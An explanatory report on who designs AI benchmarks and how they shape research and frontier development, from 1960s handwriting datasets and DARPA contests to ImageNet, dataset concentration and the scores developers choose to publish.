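# Who chooses which AI capabilities get measured, and how that shapes frontier development

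## Benchmarks, leaderboards and the move to company announcements

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Benchmarks are one kind of evaluation, a term that covers any organised test of a model, including probing by experts and trials with users. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers cite them as evidence that a method works, and investors and governments use them to judge how fast the technology is advancing. But somebody decides what goes into each test, and a capability that no test covers can improve or stagnate for years without showing up in any score.

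*More than Marketing?* (2024) reports that benchmarks began, before modern AI, as measures of computer hardware for buyers choosing among a growing range of machines, and that public agencies relied on standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly. Buyers' wish to check sellers' claims also explains much of the early history of AI benchmarks, until sellers began to report the scores themselves.

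### A small benchmark, worked through

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a benchmark has four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a small dataset from around 1960, for which Bill Highleyman and his Bell Labs colleague Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters of the alphabet and the ten digits. A scanner transferred the resulting 1,800 characters to punch cards.

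The task is to look at a scanned character and name which of the 36 it is. Another researcher, Woodrow Bledsoe, trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and kept the other ten writers back for testing. That leaves 1,440 characters to learn from and 360 to be right or wrong about. Suppose a program names 90 of the 360 correctly. Its accuracy is 25%, against roughly 3% for blind guessing. Researchers usually write the score as an average error:

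$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the program, $x_i$ is a scanned character, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $n$ is 360. The function $\ell$ gives 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the sum is 270 errors and the average is 0.75. A rival program that gets 108 characters right scores 30% and ranks higher. A leaderboard is a public ranking of programs by their scores on one or more tests. The state of the art is the best published score on a benchmark at a given time.

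A score on those 360 characters is useful only as an estimate of how the program would do on new handwriting. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that make such an estimate sound. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Highleyman's data do poorly on the last two. All 360 test characters come from ten people, so one person's odd script can cause many errors. Even if the characters were independent, chance alone would move a score near 25% by more than two percentage points in either direction, so a five-point lead would be weak evidence that one program is better.

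The shared data were still a large advance on what came before. Bledsoe and a co-author had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method on hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated the method on their own dataset, its accuracy was 19.6%. The handwriting was different, so the lower score doesn't make the earlier figure dishonest, but without common data no outsider could have known how much the result depended on the handwriting. Other laboratories asked for copies of the dataset, and Highleyman mailed them out for the cost of reproduction and shipping. It became the standard mostly because it was available, and Highleyman called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

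MNIST, a later benchmark for handwritten digits, became saturated, as successful benchmarks tend to. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have such similar scores, near the top, that it no longer separates them. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or 13 mistakes in every 10,000 images.

### Goodhart's law, contamination and construct validity

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the worry that, under competition, AI researchers may build models that exploit quirks of the test data, so that the scores misrepresent what the models can do. The Netflix Prize was a milder case. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately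 than its own. It kept the test set private, so competitors could not tailor their entries to it, and the accuracy of the winning entry in 2009 was real. But competitors had become focused on climbing the leaderboard. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Goodhart's law explains only part of this, because Netflix had also started streaming in 2007 and by 2009 cared more about what people watched than how they rated it.

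Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It breaks the independence condition, because the model can reproduce a stored answer without being able to solve the problem. Orr and Kang report that a dataset commonly used to train language models contained evaluation examples from GLUE, a collection of tests of English-language understanding. Statisticians would have kept the test set secret, but machine-learning researchers, as Hardt observes, put theirs on the internet for anyone to use. Companies train language models on text from the internet, so contamination can happen without anybody trying to cheat.

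Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is supposed to test whether a program can recognise objects. Each photograph has a single label, however many objects it shows, and the labels came mostly from online workers who indicated whether a named object was visible. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit by Tsipras and others, which found that the label can refer to something in the background or half hidden. A program that names the main object in such a photograph is marked wrong.

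### How a funder came to set the tests

Highleyman's dataset spread because researchers requested it, but the tests that reorganised the field came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military and was AI's main funder for decades. At first, DARPA placed almost no checks on the research it funded. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the period from archives and 45 interviews. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing work in the early 1960s, believed in the rule "Fund people, not projects!", and the agency gave millions of dollars to a few elite university groups with little control over how they used it. In the 1980s, programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they were funding. A history that DARPA commissioned describes them studying the body language, and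 even the perspiration, of researchers giving talks.

Speech recognition researchers promised far more than they delivered. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the attraction of the field to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from one programme in the early 1970s, funding largely stopped until the mid-1980s. Then Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest, and Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, ran the first one in 1987. Accounts differ over who deserves the credit. Koch and Peterson attribute the idea to Sears, while Orr and Kang attribute it to Wayne. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek, who led speech and translation research at IBM. In all of these accounts, the idea came from outside the university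 groups that DARPA had been supporting.

The method became known as the Common Task Framework. The statistician Donoho (2017), drawing on the linguist Mark Liberman's account, describes its ingredients: training data open to everyone, a set of competitors with the same task, and a referee who runs each entry on test data that no competitor has seen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, served as referee. It prepared the test data, kept them from competitors and scored the entries. Competitors had to share their methods afterwards, so that the losers could learn from them too.

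Two systems entered the contest in 1987. A team at Carnegie Mellon University brought a program built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies brought a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how probable each sequence of sounds and words is. The score was the share of words a system got right, a crude measure because trivial words counted as much as crucial ones. The hidden Markov model won narrowly, then won decisively the next year, when five more teams joined. Such models had been around since the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". The contest settled a debate that had gone on for years, but the models' rise was also partly due to the faster computers and more plentiful recordings available by 1987.

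The contests let DARPA check progress without having to trust the researchers it funded. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that Wayne restarted funding by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. Kenneth Church took part in the revival of data-driven language research, so this is a participant's account, and nobody can test what would have happened without the contests. It is hard to reconcile with the account in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), in which the 1987 result helped cause 25 years of declining interest and funding. That account may be true of rule-based AI, but in speech and language the tests brought funding back.

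The researchers gave up some independence in return. DARPA chose which problems mattered, divided them into tasks with measurable answers, and invited company laboratories to compete alongside the universities. Liberman recalled one speech researcher complaining that it was "like being in first grade again". The conditions later became stricter. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with senior language researchers, who remembered an earlier age of "patient money" that required no deliverables. One dated the change to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and summed up his attitude as "show me the metrics". Some regretted that ideas that scored badly at first, including neural networks, had gone without support.

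Researchers nevertheless used the method far more than their funding required. A laboratory with its own set-aside test data could measure the effect of a change to its system within an hour, and some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Conferences began to host their own contests, and companies began to sponsor them. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. Authority over what counted as progress had spread from DARPA to anyone who could get a benchmark adopted.

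### ImageNet and the 2012 result

The best-known case is the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. It used roughly a million photographs in 1,000 classes (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any competitor's. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly the following year, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the shift to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

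Koch and Peterson, who are more careful about what the contest did, note that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a network from 1989. What had changed was the use of graphics cards for training, which let its makers go from about 10,000 adjustable parameters to 60 million, and similar trends were under way on other datasets. The hardware made the gain possible, but the shared test let everyone see its size at once, by a measure they had already accepted, which probably helps explain why researchers changed direction so quickly.

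### From conference papers to company posts

AlexNet's results appeared in a peer-reviewed paper at an academic conference. But many concluded from them that bigger networks and bigger datasets give better scores, and bigger networks cost more. Koch and Peterson argue that this moved power from government to large technology firms, and that quick benchmark comparisons let the field rely less on slower checks such as peer review.

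Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, now usually publish their results themselves. They typically include a selection of scores in the release announcement, the public post or press release that introduces a new model. They report the model's tests, including safety tests, in a longer document called a system card. Peer-reviewed papers on the same models often come later or not at all.

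When Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the state of the art on 30, according to Orr and Kang. It also claimed the first score above human performance on MMLU, a test for language models that spans 57 subjects. In the same report, Google acknowledged that test questions might have leaked into the training data. Under the DARPA system, a funder set the task, a separate agency held the test data, and researchers had their systems tested. In a launch like Gemini's, the developer chooses the benchmarks, runs the tests and announces the results, though outsiders wrote many of the questions.

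Those outsiders include academics, who wrote GLUE and MMLU. Data vendors, which sell training and test material to developers, can also write benchmarks. Non-profits build tests or pay for them. For example, the Gates Foundation and other philanthropies put up more than $110,000 for a 2023 contest to tell students' essays from those of a language model. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test models. Some are embedded evaluators, with continuing access inside the company close to that of an employee. Governments can commission tests, as DARPA did, or run their own. They are particularly interested in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biology or cyberattacks. Investors can also pay for tests, and they are part of the audience for the results. Orr and Kang argue that companies use benchmark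 figures to attract investment. But before a release only the developer has the model, so anyone else who wants to test it then needs the developer's permission.

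## How research communities settle on a few benchmarks

Anyone can publish a benchmark, but Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found that many of the 1,688 they studied in computer vision and language processing never came into wide use. Outside government contests, no committee chooses which benchmarks become widely used. Authors and reviewers settle on them through a long series of separate decisions, and early decisions influence later ones.

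### From one paper to a requirement

A benchmark usually starts in a paper, either as the main contribution, like the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, or alongside a new method, like a popular collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) write that some benchmarks draw many submissions early, especially if they have a public leaderboard, and that early citations probably bring more. Others never catch on, which they attribute to the area already having too many tests or the new one being awkward to run.

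One influential paper can also revive a test. In 2016 researchers published a test of whether a program can match a verb to its subject. It became more popular after others used it to argue that recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, handled sentence structure better than Transformers, the newer design behind today's language models.

Reviewers then make the habit harder to break. Once several well-known papers report scores on the same test, a reviewer can easily compare a new method with them, and will probably ask for the score if it's missing. Reporting that score only requires adding a row to a table. An author who prefers a different test has to persuade the reviewer that it is better, and usually has to run all the rival methods on it too, because nobody else has. The evidence for the reviewers' role comes mostly from researchers' recollections. Koch and Peterson,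 who found that top scores became necessary for publication at the main venues, relied mainly on interviews.

Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remembered conferences where everybody knew each other. The field grew rapidly around 2000, and some of them also saw benchmarks as a way to track progress when knowing each other was no longer enough. Researchers could become extremely dependent on one small dataset. CIFAR-10, for example, contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it.

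### How concentrated the tests had become by 2020

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) made the first field-wide measurement in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue that links papers to the datasets they use and the tasks they address. It was created at Facebook AI Research and filled largely by volunteers. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers and 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, with yearly trends from 2015 to 2020.

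For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the number economists use for income inequality. If $n$ is the number of datasets in use, $x_i$ is how often papers use dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Suppose papers on some task use four datasets 13, 3, 3 and 1 times. The differences between the six pairs are 10, 10, 12, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 36. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 72. The average is 5, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 5 = 160, and $G$ is 0.45. Small samples bias the result downwards, so Koch and colleagues multiply it by $n/(n-1)$. Here that is 4/3, which gives 0.60. The corrected value ranges from 0, when each dataset is used five times, to 1, when a single dataset accounts for all 20 uses.

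By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, the same as in the example. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was weaker for language tasks, and whether they became more concentrated at all depended on the statistical model.

Researchers often used datasets made for a different task, which accounted for 57.8% of dataset use in the median task. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and only 27.4% in language. In image generation, just 7.49% of papers evaluated on datasets developed for that task. Datasets built for the task at hand made up 62.5% of the distinct datasets in the median task, but papers used them less than the borrowed ones. Borrowing isn't necessarily bad practice. Some researchers add new labels to fit an old dataset to a new problem, while others reuse it unchanged,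 and the catalogue doesn't separate the two.

Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample, if each dataset is credited to its last author's employer. There are innocent reasons for this, since large datasets are expensive, some require private data, and a comparison only works if many people use the same test. But funders' interests can matter. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading face-recognition datasets, which accounted for about a third of use. Microsoft later withdrew one of them, MS-Celeb-1M, after a privacy controversy. Koch and colleagues suggest that a few institutions may shape the field's agenda through their datasets, but say they did not test this.

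In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) used about 2,000 results to study who improved scores on 25 popular benchmarks. They grouped researchers into communities by a wider set of links than co-authorship. Hybrid communities that drew on several institutions and kept returning to a benchmark were more likely to improve the state of the art. Experience with a test may well help, since a returning team already has working code and knows the quirks of the data, but the same pattern would also appear if the most capable and best-funded teams entered more often. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending the results beyond the benchmarks they selected.

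### Attention to tests after the language-model boom

Those studies describe the field before ChatGPT. In October 2025, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez asked whether attention was still concentrated on a few tests now that many more organisations were releasing models. Their paper, *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, compared 418 models with a registry of 248 language-model benchmarks. No more than two new model producers had appeared in any year before 2021, but by early 2025 there were more than 150 in total.

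To measure the influence of a benchmark, they combined its citations $c$ with its stars $s$ on GitHub, the site where developers share code and bookmark projects:

$$a = \log(1 + c) + 0.25\,\log(1 + s)$$

They then split each benchmark's score equally among the institutions whose staff wrote it. The score uses logarithms, so a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 1,000 stars scores only about 1.5 times as much as one with 100 of each. An institution's total therefore depends heavily on how many benchmarks its staff helped to write.

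By this measure the top institution had 31% of all influence and the top three had 49%, while the most prolific model producer accounted for only 17% of models. This comparison is uncertain, partly because the reported figures conflict. Cebrian and colleagues also report the sum of the squared institutional shares, a standard measure of market concentration, as about 0.042. A 31% share would add 0.096 to that sum by itself, so the two figures can't both describe the same data. If the sum is right, the largest share is at most about 20%, not far above the 17% for models. The headline Gini coefficient is 0.89, but the robustness checks start from 0.675 and fall to as low as 0.578 after adjusting for the age of each benchmark. Cebrian and colleagues also used a language model to identify authors' affiliations, which adds errors of unknown size.

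Even the lower Gini figures indicate a very uneven distribution, so attention is probably still concentrated. It is uncertain how concentrated it is, and whether it is more concentrated than model-making. The estimates suggest that concentration has declined over time, but their error margins include no change.

The same paper includes a simulation of what might reduce the concentration. At each step, a new evaluator either publishes a test or picks an existing one. A test with twice the following is about 2.8 times as likely to be picked, but a test's chance of being picked falls as it becomes overused. When almost no new tests were published, one test ended up with nearly all the use. Concentration collapsed once roughly one evaluator in 10,000 published a new test, while a stronger aversion to overused tests made little difference. The simulation assumes that popular tests attract evaluators,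 so it isn't evidence that real researchers choose this way. If they do, it suggests that adding tests would spread attention more effectively than warning people off the old ones.

### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tests would matter less if the same model won on all of them. Take two models and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Average without task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
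| Model A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 80 |
| Model B | 70 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 72.5 |

Model B wins when all three tasks are counted, but model A wins if task 2 is dropped. Whoever chose whether to include task 2 therefore determined the winner, perhaps without having seen either model. Dehghani and colleagues, who worked at Google and DeepMind, call this the benchmark lottery, in which a method can look superior partly because the community adopted tests that happen to suit it.

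The top-ranked model on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, depends on which of its eight language tasks are included in the average. Researchers took the scores of 55 models and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings.

This is good evidence that close contests depend on the choice of tasks, but weaker evidence that a poor method could win. Many of the 55 models were variants of the Transformer, so small changes in the mix of tasks could easily reorder them, and 49 of the 55 never came first on any selection of four tasks. The larger worry is that researchers then tune and extend the winner, which improves it further, and nobody finds out what the same effort would have done for the runner-up.

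Having no standard test creates a different problem. In research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, researchers have more freedom to choose their own datasets and scoring rules. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this lets them choose tests that suit their models, even without meaning to. A fixed standard removes that freedom but gives everyone the same bias.

### Did benchmarking narrow the field's ideas?

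In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch, who led the 2021 study of datasets, and David Peterson argue more broadly that benchmarking helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", a field devoted to one approach (ever-larger deep learning models) and one standard of merit (accuracy).

The argument is that if publication depends on a state-of-the-art score, the safest career plan is to take the current best method and improve it a little. Someone with an unfamiliar method has to beat methods that others have tuned for years, and do so at the first attempt. Focusing on the score also makes a method's other merits harder to see. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so made it clear when a method needed little data. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of final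 accuracies, which doesn't show that advantage.

To support their argument, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading venues, for keywords from five approaches to AI. Work on deep learning took off after AlexNet, while work on the other approaches stayed level. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that takes up their argument, describes the older methods as having rapidly faded away, but the counts show only that their share fell as the field grew.

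The dates complicate any simple version of the claim. Benchmarks had been central since the late 1980s, yet for about 25 years several families of methods took turns in fashion, including decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which sort examples by drawing the widest possible boundary between classes. Koch and Peterson's explanation is that data and computing power were scarce enough to keep all these methods fairly competitive on accuracy, and that theorists and reviewers still rewarded other qualities. On their account, then, benchmarking alone wasn't enough to make one method dominant; that also required a method that kept improving with more hardware, and companies that could pay for the hardware. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a closely related paper, describes a mutual influence in which benchmarks favoured deep learning, and deep learning models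 were so opaque that researchers found it harder to judge them by anything except benchmarks.

Benchmarks may also have widened the range of ideas the field took seriously. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, many researchers before 2012 regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that striking results on a familiar benchmark were needed to overcome this stigma, and that without such benchmarks the change might have taken many more years. If Wilson is right, results on a shared test led researchers to accept a good idea that they had rejected because of their theoretical tastes.

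Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, are more concerned with the ideas that benchmarks leave out. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. Jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. They argue that selecting ideas by benchmark score puts such ideas at a disadvantage. They expect this disadvantage to grow as researchers ask whether AI systems are safe and interpretable, because people have to work out what those words mean before anyone can score systems on them.

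The historical cases that Lotfi and colleagues cite fit their argument unevenly. Support vector machines beat neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and attention moved away from what later became the dominant method. Here the benchmarks did give a misleading signal about the future, though neural networks at the time also lacked the data and hardware they needed. Neural machine translation existed by 1997 but became competitive only around 2014. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually validated the idea, and claim only that benchmarks delayed it. The third case is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper didn't claim to produce better samples than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough". Reviewers still let this promising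 idea through without a winning score, and the paper became one of the most cited in machine learning.

We know about these three ideas because they survived. The ideas that disappeared would best support the argument, but nobody has a list of them. Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they also propose long-term funding, and venues for work that can't be compared on standard tests. Both proposals seem worth trying even if the tax is small, since they would leave the existing tests in place.

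### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including that they narrow research goals and favour large companies, but defends their use for ranking models. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models often stays the same. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carry over to many other datasets. In a harder test, researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

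This answers part of the lottery argument. Researchers who conclude from a lead on ImageNet that image classification in general has improved are making what Freiesleben and Zezulka call an extrapolation inference, which needs support such as evidence that the lead holds on other datasets. But the models in these comparisons were products of the ImageNet era. A stable order among them doesn't show whether a neglected family of methods would have done better after ten years of comparable effort, so it doesn't refute the monoculture argument.

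Buyers also can't tell from a reliable ranking whether the best model is good enough. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the exaptation paper, distinguishes in *Compass and certificate* between guiding research and certifying that a system is ready for use. Researchers choosing which of two designs to develop need to know only which is better, but a hospital deciding whether to install either one needs to know the error rate on its own patients.

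Hardt does not extend the defence to today's language models. Their developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model can rank higher because it was trained on more material resembling the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. A second problem is that modern benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, where including even weak models can change which model comes first.

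Suppose a leaderboard orders models A and B from the earlier table by their average rank on the three tasks instead of their average score. B ranks second, first and first, for an average of 1.33, and beats A, which averages 1.67. Then two weak models are added, which score 80 and 75 on the first task and 50 on each of the others. B falls to fourth on the first task, so its average becomes 2. A still averages 1.67 and now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

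### What usage counts can show about cause

Counts of papers and citations can show that attention is concentrated, roughly when it became so, and whose datasets benefit, but they can't establish that the tests caused researchers to abandon other ideas. Researchers may have turned to deep learning because it scored well on the tests. They may just as well have turned to it because it worked, and then used the same tests as other deep learning researchers. Cheap graphics processors and company money would have encouraged both. A citation doesn't show whether the author admired the test, was criticising it or expected a reviewer to ask for it, and a catalogue of published papers leaves out the projects that people gave up.

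Better evidence would come from rejected papers and their reviews, or from comparing research areas that adopted a standard test at different times but had similar access to hardware. The 2021 figures allow a rough version of that comparison. Language researchers borrowed far fewer datasets than vision researchers, and their dataset use was becoming concentrated more slowly, if at all, yet deep learning took over both fields. This is some evidence against the idea that concentrating on a few datasets was the main cause of deep learning's rise, but it is limited because the figures begin in 2015, when the shift was already under way.

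## How frontier developers choose the scores they announce

Researchers settle on a test over thousands of papers, but a frontier developer can choose a new set of tests for each model, and outsiders see only the scores it announces. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that a release now often comes with 40 or more scores. These come from a small fraction of the tests the developer ran to compare versions of the model and decide which one to release.

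For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek studied that selection by reading the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 and recording by hand every benchmark mentioned. The models came from seven Western developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers found benchmarks in the announcements of 112 models, 231 benchmarks in all. They then grouped the benchmarks by what each benchmark's creators said it measured.

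The sample covers a single year, so it can't show how developers' habits changed over time. It also leaves out system cards and technical reports, where developers publish many other results. One person assigned most of the categories and the other two reviewed them, so there is no measure of how often independent readers would have agreed.

### Who writes the tests

Of the people who wrote these benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. Only 0.4% worked in government, although government agencies had set many of the field's tests in the 1980s and 1990s. The industry share was highest for new benchmarks that Western developers highlighted:

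| Benchmarks highlighted by | Authors in industry, all years | Authors in academia, all years | Authors in industry, published 2025 | Authors in academia, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | 43.9% | 39.0% | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Baack and colleagues interpret this as a decline in independent benchmarks. They may be right, but the sample includes only older benchmarks that developers still used in 2025, while it includes many new ones that developers may never use again. If company-made tests tend to be short-lived, the newest group would always have a larger share of industry authors. The shares also count authors rather than benchmarks, so one paper with a very long author list can change them.

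Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the 231 benchmarks and then highlighted their own models' scores on them. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. Just over half of the 36 date from 2025.

A test made by a developer can still become common property. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an existing test, and published the best 500 in August 2024. Rival developers adopted it, and it was the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 sample. (Baack and colleagues list it as a 2025 benchmark, so their figures for that year are slightly off.)

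*VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a test for mental-health chatbots, says that one good reason to release a new test with a new model is that the model may have saturated the old tests or have abilities that none of them covers. The bad reason it describes is that the developer had access to the new test during training and could have optimised the model for it, so a top score may mostly reflect that early access.

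Data vendors also write prominent tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists its organisers as Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Scale also released SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers moving to it as their scores on the easier SWE-bench Verified neared the maximum. A vendor gains when developers believe that their models still need expert training data, and a test that every leading model fails gives them a good reason to buy more, possibly from the vendor that wrote it. The Center for AI Safety has a different interest, since it uses such scores to inform debate about AI risk. Neither interest makes the questions bad, and a vendor that already employs experts is well placed to write hard ones.

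### A few common tests and many used once

Some developers release far more models than others, so a simple count of announcements would favour the tests that the busiest developers like. Baack and colleagues therefore score popularity as

$$P = \sqrt{N_{\text{developers}} \times N_{\text{releases}}}$$

A benchmark that 9 developers highlight in 40 releases scores $\sqrt{9 \times 40}$, or about 19. One that only 2 developers highlight in 60 releases scores $\sqrt{2 \times 60}$, or about 11. Counting releases alone would have ranked the second benchmark higher.

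By this score, the most popular benchmark of 2025 was AIME 2025, a set of problems from a contest for American high-school students. GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ranked next. Use fell quickly down the ranking, from 46.8% of the releases analysed for AIME 2025 to 24.5% for the tenth most highlighted benchmark and 16.0% for the fifteenth. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in just one release.

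Baack and colleagues conclude that announcements allow very limited comparison between models. The 63.2% figure alone doesn't show this, because it gives a test used once the same weight as a test used everywhere. If ten developers all reported the same five tests and each added three of its own, 30 of the 35 tests (86%) would each be used by only one developer, yet anyone could compare all ten models on five of the eight scores in each announcement. Better evidence is that even AIME 2025, the most used test, was missing from more than half of the releases, and the other tests were used far less.

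Zeng and Papailiopoulos found similar gaps when they collected public scores up to May 2026. After they removed the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, they still had scores for only 23.3% of the possible pairs among 84 models and 133 benchmarks. But they also found that the missing scores are fairly predictable. To a good approximation, each model needs only two numbers, $a_m$ and $c_m$, and each benchmark has two weights, $u_b$ and $v_b$. After some rescaling, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

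$$s_{mb} \approx a_m u_b + c_m v_b$$

Two such factors explained more than 90% of the variation in models' scores on shared benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict the rest of a model's public scores from its scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, with a median error of about four points.

This suggests that a developer can't make a weak model look strong just by choosing among the popular tests. But the choice can change which of two closely matched models scores higher. For example, if one model has strengths of 8 and 2 in two abilities and its rival has 7 and 4, the first scores 66 to the rival's 69 on a test that weights those abilities 7 and 5, but 74 to 67 on a test that weights them 9 and 1. An error of four points is also larger than many leads that developers advertise. The analysis covers only abilities with published test results, so we can learn little from it about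 the ones that announcements ignore.

### The weight of mathematics, and changing labels

Four of the fifteen most popular benchmarks in the 2025 sample contain only mathematics problems. Baack and colleagues list six more as partly testing mathematics, although by their own breakdown one of these, GPQA Diamond, contains only chemistry, physics and biology. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from engineering to the humanities.

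Developers report so many mathematics scores partly because contests are convenient. They supply new problems every year, already checked, with answers that a computer can mark. But Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that students take the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

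Companies can also report the same test under different headings. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that highlighted it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba variously used it to illustrate instructions, "post-training" and "text". Some of these labels are defensible, since programming requires reasoning, but they make it harder for readers to notice that two companies are reporting the same test. A reader who sees good results under both "reasoning" and "coding" may also count one ability twice.

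The labels are loosest for tests of general knowledge. Of the releases analysed, 74.5% highlighted at least one of five such benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam. The papers introducing these benchmarks all distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. Several try to ensure that questions require reasoning by making the answers hard to look up, but obscure facts are also hard to look up. The MMLU-Pro and MMMU papers aim to track progress towards "Expert AGI", which a framework from Google DeepMind researchers defines as matching the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework doesn't specify the tasks or how to test them.

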